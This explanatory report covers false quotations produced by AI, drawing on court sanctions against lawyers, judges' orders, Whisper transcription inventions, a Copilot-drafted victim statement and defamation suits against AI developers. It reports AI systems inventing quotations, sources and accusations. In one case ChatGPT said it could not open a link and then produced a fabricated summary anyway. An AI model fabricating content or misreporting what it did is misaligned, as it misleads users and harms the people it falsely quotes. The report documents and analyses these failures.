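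Most of the cases he quoted were real. The brief attributed a passage about repeated requests for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) to a 2011 case called *Schimmel v. Levin*. The passage ended, "This policy applies even when the prior motion was denied on procedural grounds." That rule would have helped Noland, because her opponents had refiled a motion that a judge had rejected for giving too little notice. But *Schimmel* never mentions summary judgment, and California's Supreme Court had already held that trial courts may reconsider such motions.

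According to Mixon in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, the lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, used ChatGPT to improve his brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok. All 21 false quotations still reached the court. A second chatbot is a useful check only if it opens the cited opinion and searches for the quoted words.

Mostafavi told the court that he had not known AI could invent legal authorities and had not meant to deceive. The judges believed him but held that lawyers have a basic duty to read the cases they cite. They added that the press had covered the problem for years and that the State Bar had issued guidance in November 2023. Mostafavi also argued that the errors were isolated and that other cases supported his points. The judges replied that the errors ran through both briefs and that it was not their job to find real cases for him.

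The judges ordered Mostafavi to pay the court $10,000, an amount they called conservative because he had shown remorse, and sent the opinion to the State Bar. They could have dismissed Noland's appeal, but nothing suggested that she knew about the fabrications, so they considered it and ruled against her on the merits.

The court declined to make Mostafavi pay the other side's lawyers, partly because those lawyers had not alerted it to the 21 fabricated quotations in one brief. They seem to have learned of the problem only when the judges asked Mostafavi to explain himself, even though they had a strong motive to find the fabrications and free access to the originals.

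### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on false material from an AI system. Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, finds these decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

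That figure covers other errors as well as false quotations. Charlotin labels the errors in each case, using "Fabricated" for an authority that doesn't exist, "False Quotes" for invented wording and "Misrepresented" for a real authority that doesn't support the lawyer's point. One case can have all three labels. The database also includes some false exhibits and other material unrelated to judges' words.

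Charlotin's "False Quotes" label probably misses a lot of invented wording. For *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, he records ten fabricated authorities, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation, but the nonexistent cases came with invented quotations too. When challenged, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

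A false quotation from a real case is usually harder to detect than a nonexistent case. A search for the nonexistent case turns up nothing, but the false quotation comes with a genuine case name and perhaps a page number, so the reader has to open the opinion and look for the quoted words.

Charlotin's database leaves out mere allegations and doesn't try to track every false citation or every use of AI in court. It can't include errors that nobody noticed or that lawyers corrected before a judge wrote about them. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves.

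A British count is similarly incomplete because it could include only cases with published judgments. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a junior solicitor had used an invented quotation from a statute that does not exist.

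In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit cited Charlotin's database and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". His later figures suggest a decline, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. The decline is probably real, though he is still adding cases, so the counts for the latest quarters may rise. The quarterly figures also combine every kind of error, so they are weak evidence about false quotations in particular.

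### Deleting the quotation marks is not a correction

Delaware's Court of Chancery has ruled on a lawyer's faulty brief in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a dispute over legal fees. The defendants reported fabricated quotations and citations five days after he filed the brief. The next day, he submitted a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the original account of the cases.

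The corrected version still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that people who manage a company's affairs almost always share its financial interests. The case is about someone using corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain that idea. Vice Chancellor Lori Will wrote that the lawyer had compounded the original problem by preserving "the fabricated legal synthesis". The lawyer had also complained that his opponents should have talked to him before telling the court. Will answered that lawyers have nothing to negotiate when one of them submits false citations.

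The Delaware Chancery Court later ordered the Richards Layton & Finger attorney to pay $2,500 but did not penalise his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. Brinsa reports that he chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

*Noland* established that lawyers in California must read what they cite before filing. Under *Leiske*, a lawyer who discovers a false quotation must also go back to the opinion and check what it held. A false paraphrase is harder for a judge to check than a false quotation because there are no exact words to search for.

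Penalties do not closely follow the number of errors. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 over a reply brief with 21 errors, even though it found her explanations evasive and misleading (Mealey's, *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors*, 2026). In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* (2026), a former federal prosecutor filed an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations. The court thought his conduct would ordinarily justify serious sanctions, but it only reprimanded him publicly because he had already suffered professionally.

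### False quotations in judges' own orders

Judges can publish false quotations too, and their orders carry more authority than a lawyer's brief. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. According to a letter to Neals from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Grassley (2025), the defendants' lawyers wrote to the judge three weeks later to say that his opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they never made, and quoted earlier decisions that did not contain the words.

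Before Neals withdrew the opinion, lawyers had already cited it as precedent in other cases, according to one of the defendants' lawyers (The Washington Times, 2025). The withdrawal did not remove the citations from those filings, and their readers might not have known that anything was wrong with the opinion.

Neals explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and that the court had published an early draft before the usual reviews. The same summer, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary order that misquoted state law and referred to nonexistent parties and declarations (written witness statements), according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Citing a nonexistent declaration is close to inventing a witness, though the published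 accounts don't give the supposed testimony.

Nobody seems to know how often this happens. The office that administers the federal courts keeps no statistics on judges who withdraw opinions containing hallucinations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). In the CorMedix case, the people misquoted were parties to the lawsuit, who knew what they had said and had lawyers who would read every line of the opinion.

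### Software that adds words to a recording

Speech transcription creates a different kind of false quotation, in which software adds words to what a real person said. Whisper, a speech recognition system that OpenAI released in 2022, produces a transcript one token at a time, based on the audio and the text it has already written. During a long pause in the audio, it may add words that plausibly follow the previous ones, much as a chatbot does.

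The best-known study of this problem is *Careless Whisper* by Koenecke and colleagues (2024). They ran 13,140 short audio clips through the 2023 version of Whisper and looked for whole phrases or sentences in the transcripts that were not in the audio. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

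About 1% of the transcripts contained such inventions. The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful because they described violence, made false associations or implied false authority. One speaker had talked about a boy who was going to take an umbrella, but in Whisper's transcript the boy killed a number of people.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the comparison group. Pauses seem to explain much of the difference. Whisper invented text more often in clips with a larger share of time without speech, and people with aphasia tend to pause for longer. They may also find it harder than most people to dispute a transcript.

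A 1% rate of invention per short clip can add up over a long recording. If an interview consisted of 100 such clips and each had an independent 1% chance of an invention, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real errors cluster in recordings with many pauses, so some interviews would have several inventions and most would have fewer than under this assumption of independence.

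These figures describe one company's software from 2023, so they do not show how often the systems that hospitals and police forces use today invent text. The effect of pauses is more likely to remain relevant, at least for systems that generate text in the same way. A fair test of a new system should therefore include hesitant speakers and long silences as well as clear, fluent speech.

### A victim's statement written by Copilot

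A record can also misrepresent a speaker when the transcript is accurate. In *R v Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal in London decided in September 2026, a man had pleaded guilty to offences including grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade. Before his sentencing, a police officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft's Copilot and asked it to write the victim personal statement, which is meant to tell the court in the victim's own words how the crime affected her.

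*AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes an officer who used Copilot to write a victim's statement. The officer wanted it to meet the guideline for a higher category of harm, and told Copilot to aim for the highest sentence and "the most tear-jerking" statement possible. The result drew on what the victim had said, but the appeal judges thought it read like rhetoric or advocacy. It is closer to an altered quotation than a fabricated one, because the software reworded an account the victim had given.

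The offender argued on appeal that the prosecution should not have relied on the statement. The judges called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said police should never prepare a witness statement in this way, but they did not reduce the 44-month sentence. The sentencing judge had used only two details from the statement, that the attacker wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her, and both were also in her interview.

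The court could establish this because the interview transcript survived. The offender, who stood to gain a shorter sentence, challenged the statement. If Copilot had made the victim's account milder, he would have had no reason to complain, and only the victim or the officer might have noticed. Dolan and Hill say the officer is under investigation over this and other cases.

Police officers are allowed to write a statement for a witness, and lawyers often help draft one. The witness should then read it, or hear it read aloud, and sign it as true. This check is weaker than it seems, because a witness can recognise the events and sign without noticing that some of the words are not theirs.

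Bot Mutiny reports that in October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, recommended that witnesses of fact declare that no AI tool had generated or influenced the substance of their statements. The proposal covers civil cases, so it would not have applied to *Gibson*. The declaration also depends on the witness knowing how someone else prepared the statement.

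### Who can check the words

How easily someone can expose a false quotation depends on who sees the record and whether the original words survive.

| Record | Who is likely to object | What they can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| A brief quoting a judge | The opposing lawyer or the court | The published opinion |
| A court order quoting a party | The party's lawyers | The party's own documents and testimony |
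| A witness statement | The witness, or a defendant whom it hurts | The interview recording or transcript |
| A medical note quoting a patient | The patient, if they ever see it | The audio, if the clinic kept it |

Quotations from judges are easy to check. Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a non-profit, for comparing AI's legal work with real court records. The defendants in *Leiske* found the false quotations within days. Noland's opponents could have checked too but did not, so access to the original does not guarantee that anyone will look at it.

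A patient has fewer chances to find an error. A note that wrongly records her as saying she stopped taking her tablets may go to other doctors without her reading it. If she does read it months later, she may not remember exactly what she said, and her doctor may reasonably trust the note over her memory. Once the clinic deletes the recording, neither of them can check what she said.

Keeping the audio until the patient has had time to review the note would solve part of this problem, but it would also mean storing sensitive recordings for longer, and many patients would never check. A clinic could make checking easier by using software that links each quoted sentence to the moment in the recording when the patient supposedly said it, so a doctor could listen to those few seconds before signing the note.

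## Does a false quotation do harm that other false statements do not?

A false quotation can do extra harm because readers take it as the person's own account of what they think or did. For example, an invented confession is probably more damaging than a writer's unsupported claim that someone is guilty. But many false quotations do little harm, and a false accusation can ruin someone even if it contains no quotation. There is a good case for counting false quotations separately in tests and incident reports, but a weaker one for treating them as a separate kind of harm.

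### Masson v. New Yorker Magazine

In 1983 The New Yorker published Janet Malcolm's unflattering profile of Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives after turning against Freud's theories. Malcolm had taped more than 40 hours of interviews with Masson, and much of the profile consisted of long quotations from him. He sued for libel, and the suit reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). By then the case concerned six passages, none of which matched anything on the tapes word for word. Malcolm said she had also taken notes of unrecorded conversations, typed them up and thrown away the originals.

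The Court described two ways a fabricated quotation can injure someone. It can attribute a false factual claim to the speaker, such as an official's invented admission that he has a criminal conviction. It can also make the speaker appear to have a bad trait or an opinion he does not hold, whether or not the quoted claim is true. The Court's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a reporter had invented the remark, it could have harmed Lennon even if the comparison was accurate.

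Readers know that a critic who calls someone arrogant is giving an opinion, but an arrogant quotation seems to let them judge for themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court added that self-condemning statements are easy to believe, because people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they are true. One reviewer of the book version of Malcolm's profile wrote that Masson's own words, not Malcolm, showed him to be a "grandiose egotist".

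As a public figure, Masson had to prove actual malice, meaning that Malcolm knew the quotations were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He argued that knowingly changing anything beyond grammar was enough to prove this. The Court disagreed, because journalists often work from notes and have to tidy up rambling speech. It held that an altered quotation is false only if the change materially affects the meaning, including what the manner of speaking suggests about the speaker.

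The Court also rejected the appeal court's looser rule, which had protected any "rational interpretation" of what Masson said. Readers take words in quotation marks to be the speaker's statement, so a writer can't defend a false quotation as an interpretation.

| What the profile had Masson say | What he said on tape | Could a jury find a material change? |
|---|---|---|
| To two senior colleagues, he was "like an intellectual gigolo" | He was "much too junior" for them to be seen with | Yes |
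| He would have made Freud's house "a place of sex, women, fun" | Freud's library was "priceless"; at another point, he mentioned plans for great parties at the house | Yes, but this was a closer question |
| He didn't know why he had called psychoanalysis sterile in a lecture | He had said it because he believed it | Yes |
| He took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better" | He "just liked" the name | No |

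The Court allowed Masson to take five of the six passages to trial, but he never won damages. The first jury cleared the magazine, according to *Jury finds New Yorker writer acted without actual malice*, a report by the press-freedom group RCFP. A second jury found some of the quotations false and one defamatory, but decided that Malcolm had not been reckless (MTSU's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991)*).

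The material-change rule works best when there is an original statement to compare with the printed one. Emily Bender said nothing to Biharprabha, so the natural test is whether readers would think differently of her if she had said the printed sentence than if she had said nothing. They probably would not, because the sentence only mildly criticized Meta's chatbot.

### Harm without a damaged reputation

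German law protects people against some false quotations that do not harm their reputation. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 June 1980*, the Federal Constitutional Court considered a complaint by a regional leader of the Social Democrats. His Christian Democrat opponents had given their campaign speakers a model speech which claimed that he wanted to test the economy's resilience, and he denied ever saying so. The judges agreed that the remark was not dishonourable, but held that people have a right to decide how they present themselves to others and that a false attribution can violate it. Whether it does depends on how the person sees himself, so a court can't reject a complaint merely because the remark sounds like him.

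He still lost, because he couldn't prove that he had never said it. But his opponents had to specify when, how and to whom he had made the remark, and they did. A publisher that took a quotation from a chatbot would struggle to give those details.

On the same day, the court ruled for the novelist Heinrich Böll. After terrorists murdered a senior Berlin judge in 1974, a television commentator blamed intellectuals for encouraging violence and quoted Böll as calling the constitutional state a "dungheap". A lower court had found this quotation untrue but accepted two others as defensible readings of what Böll had said. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected that reasoning in its *Böll-decision* (1980). The judges wrote that a quotation has the force of a fact, and that a false one in effect makes a person testify against himself. Critics may interpret an ambiguous remark, but they must make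 clear that they are interpreting it.

The American and German courts both refused to let a writer present an interpretation as a quotation. Masson had to show that the quotations could damage his reputation, but German law also protects a person's control over what others believe they said.

To explain why losing this control is harmful, Rini and Cohen (2022) argue in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* that a fake can harm people by forcing them to respond to it. They illustrate this with a legend, almost certainly untrue, that Lyndon Johnson, as a candidate for Congress, told an aide to spread a rumour that his opponent had sex with pigs. Johnson supposedly knew that nobody would believe it but wanted to make the man deny it. Rini and Cohen think the opponent is harmed even if everyone accepts his denial, because someone has forced him to discuss a subject he would rather have left alone. They call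 this illocutionary harm, from the philosophical term for what a person does by speaking, such as denying or promising.

A false quotation can do harm even when it matches what the person thinks. In Kristen Roupenian's short story "Cat Person", a friend takes Margot's phone and sends a man a blunt message saying she isn't interested in him. Margot would never have put it that way, but she can't honestly disown the message because it is how she feels. Reuben Binns, an Oxford professor, was in a similar but milder position when an AI-generated article attributed to him a remark about robots that he more or less agreed with.

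This argument covers text as well as video, but it also applies to false statements that contain no quotation. Johnson's supposed rumour accused his opponent without attributing any words to him, and the opponent would still have had to deny it.

In *Deepfakes at face value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) gives an argument more specific to false authorship. Suppose Alice owes Bob £50 and means to pay, but Bob steals her chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly that amount. The cheque reflects a real debt, yet Bob has wronged Alice because only she had the authority to write it. An invented quotation that accurately expresses someone's opinion resembles that cheque.

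Kirkpatrick applies the idea to faces and voices, which software can use as raw material for new performances, and explicitly treats ordinary depictions such as drawings differently. A typed sentence uses nobody's face or voice, so quotations fall outside the original argument. Extending it to them seems reasonable, because the underlying interest is in being the only source of the acts that others attribute to you. The analogy is weaker for accidental misquotations. Benj Edwards, the Ars Technica reporter who mistook ChatGPT's paraphrase for a quotation, did not intend to forge anything, but Scott Shambaugh, whom he misquoted, still lost control of his words.

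Another approach starts from epistemic injustice, which means wronging people as sources of knowledge. The philosopher Miranda Fricker's main example is a listener who believes a speaker less because of prejudice. *Epistemic Injustice in Utterance Interpretation* extends this idea from whether listeners believe a speaker to how they interpret the speaker's words. But a model can invent a quotation without anyone being prejudiced, so this idea explains few cases involving AI. False quotations better fit Maitra's account in *Linguistic Injustice*, which suggests that various ways speech can go wrong all involve unfair interference with self-determination.

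None of these arguments explains what is wrong with an invented witness, because no real person has had control taken away. An invented witness instead harms readers and, when presented as a survivor of an atrocity, the real survivors.

### Do readers believe quotations more?

If a quotation lends a person's authority to a false claim, readers should find the claim more credible. In *Effect of source attribution on perception of online news stories*, 48 people read three online news stories with quotations and three without, and they rated the same stories as more credible and better in quality when quotations were included. But the versions without quotations also left out the sources, so readers may have been responding to the sources rather than the quotation marks. Results are also inconsistent, as other readers have found a crime story equally credible with and without quotations.

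There is better evidence that a trusted name makes a claim more believable. Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 2,580 WhatsApp users in Britain true or false news messages that either cited BBC News or gave no source. Citing the BBC made the messages significantly more credible. A false paraphrase beginning "According to Bender" would also use a trusted name, so this effect isn't specific to quotations.

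It is also unclear how long the damage lasts. People often continue to be influenced by false information after learning that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tested this for impressions of a person and found only mixed evidence. A corrected quotation may therefore have little lasting effect on readers who see the correction, but many readers will never see it.

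None of these experiments compared a false quotation with a false paraphrase of the same claim. The belief that quotation marks add credibility is plausible, and courts in two countries have relied on it, but little experimental evidence supports it.

### Copies that outlast the correction

Later writers can copy a false quotation as evidence of what someone thinks. An invented quotation that makes an expert sound provocative might spread further than a bland one, because science communicators in an online experiment judged a climate press release more newsworthy when it had an outside expert's quotation that introduced controversy (Jarreau, 2014, *When quotes matter*).

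Kristin Bergtora Sandvik, a legal sociologist in Oslo, found that false attributions are also hard to remove. Her *Authorship and Involuntary Attribution* (2024) describes how a chapter in an edited book cited a nonexistent article under her name, with a real journal, a volume number and a page range. The quotations were genuine but came from a paper she had written with a colleague. The title was so plausible that she searched her folders and old emails in case she had forgotten writing the article. Google Scholar listed the article with one citation, and a correction in the book would not delete that listing.

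Sandvik worried that if she said nothing, someone might later accuse her of inventing the article to inflate her record. She could at least get quick answers from the journal and the editor, and write publicly about what happened. She thinks false attributions could do more harm to researchers who have insecure jobs or study contested conflicts, for instance if one led local authorities to refuse them access for fieldwork.

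Emily Bell, whom Peter Vandermeersch misquoted in his newsletter, writes in CJR that journalists like her worry that an offhand remark will appear in countless AI biographies as the core of what they believe. An invented remark could be presented the same way.

False claims of all kinds spread from one source to another, and quotations may be easier to trace than paraphrases because their wording is fixed. The greater danger of a false quotation is that a writer who finds it in print sees no reason to look further, since it appears to be the original evidence.

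### Harmless quotations and worse falsehoods

Many false quotations do almost no harm to the person quoted. Quillette's *Show Us the Prompts* (2026) describes a university rector whose AI-written inaugural address contained four quotations, three of them invented. These mostly embarrassed the rector. In *Masson*, Justice Byron White imagined a journalist falsely quoting someone as saying that he wears contact lenses. White thought this would be a knowing falsehood, but that a judge should dismiss the libel claim.

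False statements without quotation marks can do much more harm than false quotations. If a chatbot falsely wrote that the engineer Ruth Pell had taken bribes from the dam's builder, the claim would hurt her far more than an invented remark about the spillway. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Order of the First Senate of 10 November 1998* that the right that protects people from false quotations also protects them from false claims that they belong to a group, if membership would matter to their public image.

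Some of those who emphasise the harm of fakes doubt that it is new. Rini and Cohen concede that forged letters and edited videos could cause the harms of forced denial. They see the difference as practical, since the technology makes such harms much easier to inflict. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, is more sceptical and argues that where there is a sophisticated news media, faked political videos can do major harm only under certain conditions. That is less reassuring for a linguist or a local engineer, because few journalists would investigate remarks attributed to them.

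These objections show that severity depends mainly on content, but quotation marks could still add to the harm. A fair test would compare a quotation with an unquoted statement of the same content. Readers may doubt the accusation "Pell took a bribe," but "I took the money," attributed to Pell, appears to confirm it. For a remark about contact lenses, the quotation marks make hardly any difference.

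### What a separate label would change

General classifications of AI errors tend to put false quotations under broader headings. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions fake quotations as an example of fabricated information, alongside invented historical figures and nonexistent court cases. *From Hallucination to Scheming* has a more closely related class, "Attribution & Provenance", which includes nonexistent sources cited to make a claim more credible. But it describes these as sources that a model invents to serve its own objectives, so an accidental misquotation does not fit the class well.

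The clearest exception is UIA's *Fabricated quotations*, an entry in an encyclopedia of world problems, but it is not about AI and treats the subject mainly as a fault of journalism. It covers everything from one missing word to an entirely invented statement, a range too broad to show how serious a case is. But people who check documents closely have found a separate label useful. The EBU's journalists graded quotation accuracy as its own criterion, and Damien Charlotin's database of court cases has a "False Quotes" label.

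A label in incident reports would help to record harm to the person quoted. *RealHarm* (2025) collects 68 documented failures of chatbots and similar systems, chosen because they could harm the organisation that deployed the system, so it could leave out a false quotation that hurts only the person quoted. A useful report would state the printed words, the closest thing the person really said, where any copies remain, and whether the speaker exists.

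Tests have the most to gain from treating false quotations separately, because a score for exact wording would catch invented quotations that pass meaning-based grading. That score should not be used to measure harm, though. Changing "just liked it" to "it sounded better" would fail a word-for-word check, although the Supreme Court found the difference immaterial. Developers should still count such a change as an error, because a model that changes words freely will sometimes make a material change.

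White advised authors who aren't sure of someone's words to report the story without purporting to quote. A chatbot could follow this advice by using quotation marks only for wording that software had matched to a source, and paraphrasing everything else. Readers would lose little, and they would know whose wording they were reading. The rule would not protect people whose opinions the chatbot paraphrased wrongly.

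## Can the person misquoted sue the AI developer?

A person whom a chatbot misquotes can sue its developer for defamation, but in the United States the claim is hard to win, particularly for a public figure. No reported suit against a developer appears to be based on a false quotation attributed to the person suing. The leading cases concern false accusations, such as embezzlement or sexual assault, and the two main rulings differ partly because the judges made them at different stages of litigation. Privacy or data protection claims may work better for some misquoted people, because they don't require damage to reputation.

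### What the person suing has to prove

Defamation is, roughly, a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a ruling on whether a suit against Google could go ahead, lists five elements under Delaware law:

- The statement is defamatory, meaning that it would make people think worse of its subject.
- The defendant published it, which in law means communicating it to at least one other person.
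- It refers to the person suing.
- The recipient would understand that it is defamatory.
- It caused an injury.

The person suing must also show that the defendant was at fault. A private person usually has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure, like Jeffrey Masson in his suit against The New Yorker, has to prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Actual malice must be proved by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

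A defendant usually has two chances to end a lawsuit before trial. It can first ask the judge to dismiss the case, and the judge decides whether the plaintiff's factual allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim. If the case survives, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses, a process called discovery. The defendant can then ask for summary judgment, arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. OpenAI won its case at summary judgment, while Google failed to get the case against it dismissed.

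### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun-rights website AmmoLand, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington state's attorney general. Riehl sat on the foundation's board. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he pasted parts of the complaint, the document that sets out the lawsuit's claims, into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then supplied a link to the complaint. ChatGPT at first answered that it had no internet connection and could not read the document, but after several more attempts it produced a summary anyway.

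That summary described allegations that SAF's treasurer and chief financial officer had embezzled money, and identified him as Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host. ABA Journal quotes the phrase "defrauding and embezzling funds". Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that the real complaint did not mention Walters.

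The exchange also included a kind of fabricated quotation. According to Walters's complaint against OpenAI, Riehl asked for the passage about Walters and received an invented paragraph, supposedly from SAF's court filing. ChatGPT then invented a full text for the filing. It attributed these words to SAF's lawyers, not to Walters, who sued over the accusations they contained.

Riehl already knew about the real lawsuit and had seen ChatGPT produce what he called "flat-out fictional responses". He established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

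In its first motion to dismiss, OpenAI argued that Riehl had not read the statements as defamatory, that no reasonable reader could, and that it had not published them in the legal sense. The Georgia court let the case continue to discovery. OpenAI then asked for summary judgment in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), and Judge Tracie Cason granted it on 19 May 2025. She gave three reasons, which Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, describes as independent of one another.

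Cason first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as stating facts about Walters. OpenAI's terms warned that output might not "accurately reflect real people, places, or fact", and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link. It had also disclosed a knowledge cutoff that predated SAF's lawsuit. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes Cason's conclusion that a user "like Riehl" would not have believed the output without trying to verify it.

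Walters's case was weakened because Riehl was unusually unlikely to believe ChatGPT's false claims. He had a copy of the complaint, knew the organisation from the inside and distrusted ChatGPT. A radio station manager who asked ChatGPT whether to hire Walters would have had none of these advantages. Because Cason relied on both the warnings and Riehl's knowledge, her ruling doesn't settle whether the warnings alone would have defeated Walters's claim if the reader had been that manager.

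Her second reason was that Walters had not proved fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful AI developer would have done differently, and he did not rebut an OpenAI expert's testimony that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. He argued instead that releasing ChatGPT was negligent because OpenAI knew it would produce false statements. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. She also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice, a stricter standard than the negligence he had failed to prove.

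The third problem was damages. Walters admitted under questioning that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for actual harm. He could not get punitive damages, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, which Georgia law requires. Goldman thought Walters should have dropped the case as soon as he admitted he had not been harmed.

Walters's case was a weak test of the law. Only one person read the accusation against him, and that person did not believe it. Walters also had no damages and no expert evidence of his own. The ruling comes from a state trial court, so judges elsewhere don't have to follow it.

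### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist in Tennessee, sued Google in October 2025. According to his suit, he discovered in December 2023 that Bard, a chatbot that Google merged into Gemini in February 2024, was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained publicly on X, and a Google employee corresponded with him. She later told him that she had tried to help without success and had submitted her resignation. His letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

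Starbuck based the claim on 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Nine concerned sexual misconduct, including the rape of a minor, and four placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to others, he had been convicted of violating a restraining order, had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg, and had an abused ex-wife, who does not exist. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true. As the ruling summarises them, none of the 22 attributes any words to him.

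He also says that the sources Google's AI gave for its claims were invented. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. Judge Meghan Adams rejected all three arguments on 24 July 2026.

Google also disputed publication, objecting that Starbuck had not identified who saw the statements or in what circumstances. He had mentioned his children, his colleagues and two strangers, one who asked him whether the assault allegations were true and another who believed he had taken part in the riot. He also cited an answer from Google's own AI, which stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a system he accused of constantly making things up.

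Adams accepted the figure for the time being because the system might have tracked its users and reported the number correctly. That was generous, since a chatbot can invent a user count as easily as a criminal conviction, and nothing in the ruling shows that this one had access to Google's records. The two strangers are better evidence of publication, but only for the statements they saw. Starbuck's lawyer conceded at the hearing that they could be hard to identify later in the case.

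Google also relied on *Walters*. Adams found the comparison unhelpful because the Georgia judge had ruled after discovery, with evidence about who read the output and what warnings that reader saw. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a recipient believed the statement, only that a recipient would understand it as defamatory. Riehl's disbelief might have mattered less in Delaware.

The argument over actual malice depended mostly on what Google knew. Starbuck's two letters arrived before any of the 22 statements, and he says Google did nothing. Adams had not seen the letters, because neither side had filed them. She reasoned that they might have listed the same false claims and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, who might then have failed to fix the problem. If discovery shows otherwise, this part of the case will be much weaker. A public figure suing a company must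 eventually show that particular people there, not just the organisation as a whole, acted with actual malice.

The chatbot also produced a second "admission" for Starbuck, that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people whose politics its executives disliked. Google said that leading prompts had probably produced this output. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before discovery. The second admission deserves even less weight than the user count, since a model trained to continue a conversation can easily produce a confession when a user presses for one.

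The invented sources are more relevant to false quotations. Adams wrote that fabricating sources can support a finding of actual malice, citing *Biro v. Condé Nast*, a case about an article in The New Yorker. A journalist who invents a source knows it is fake, but when a language model invents one, nobody at the company may know. Adams's ruling doesn't address this difference, which would be central to any suit over an invented quotation.

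On damages, Google argued that Tennessee law applied and that Starbuck had not described specific harm to his reputation. Adams held that emotional distress could be enough in Tennessee. Starbuck had said he feared someone would attack his family because of the accusations, and the FBI was already investigating death threats against him. The claim therefore survived under either state's law, so Adams did not need to choose between them.

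The ruling lets the case go to discovery, but it does not find that Google defamed Starbuck or even that the AI produced the statements. Delaware's standard for letting a case proceed is unusually low: a claim only has to be possible. Google had also assumed, for this motion only, that an AI system's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question. In discovery, Google can produce its warnings, and Starbuck will need evidence from outside the chatbot.

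### Other suits in the United States

A federal case in Illinois has moved in the same direction. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, sued Google after its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, stated that he was serving a life sentence. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes Keene's new complaint, filed on 14 October, which alleges that false statements continued into late September, including one that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin".

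One of the disputed Overviews cited Wikipedia as its source for the life sentence. Keene alleges that the Wikipedia article contained no such claim, so the Overview may have misattributed its accusation. He also alleges that he complained to Google in May 2025 and that the company privately apologised for an unknown error. If true, that may help him, because the court treats him as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice.

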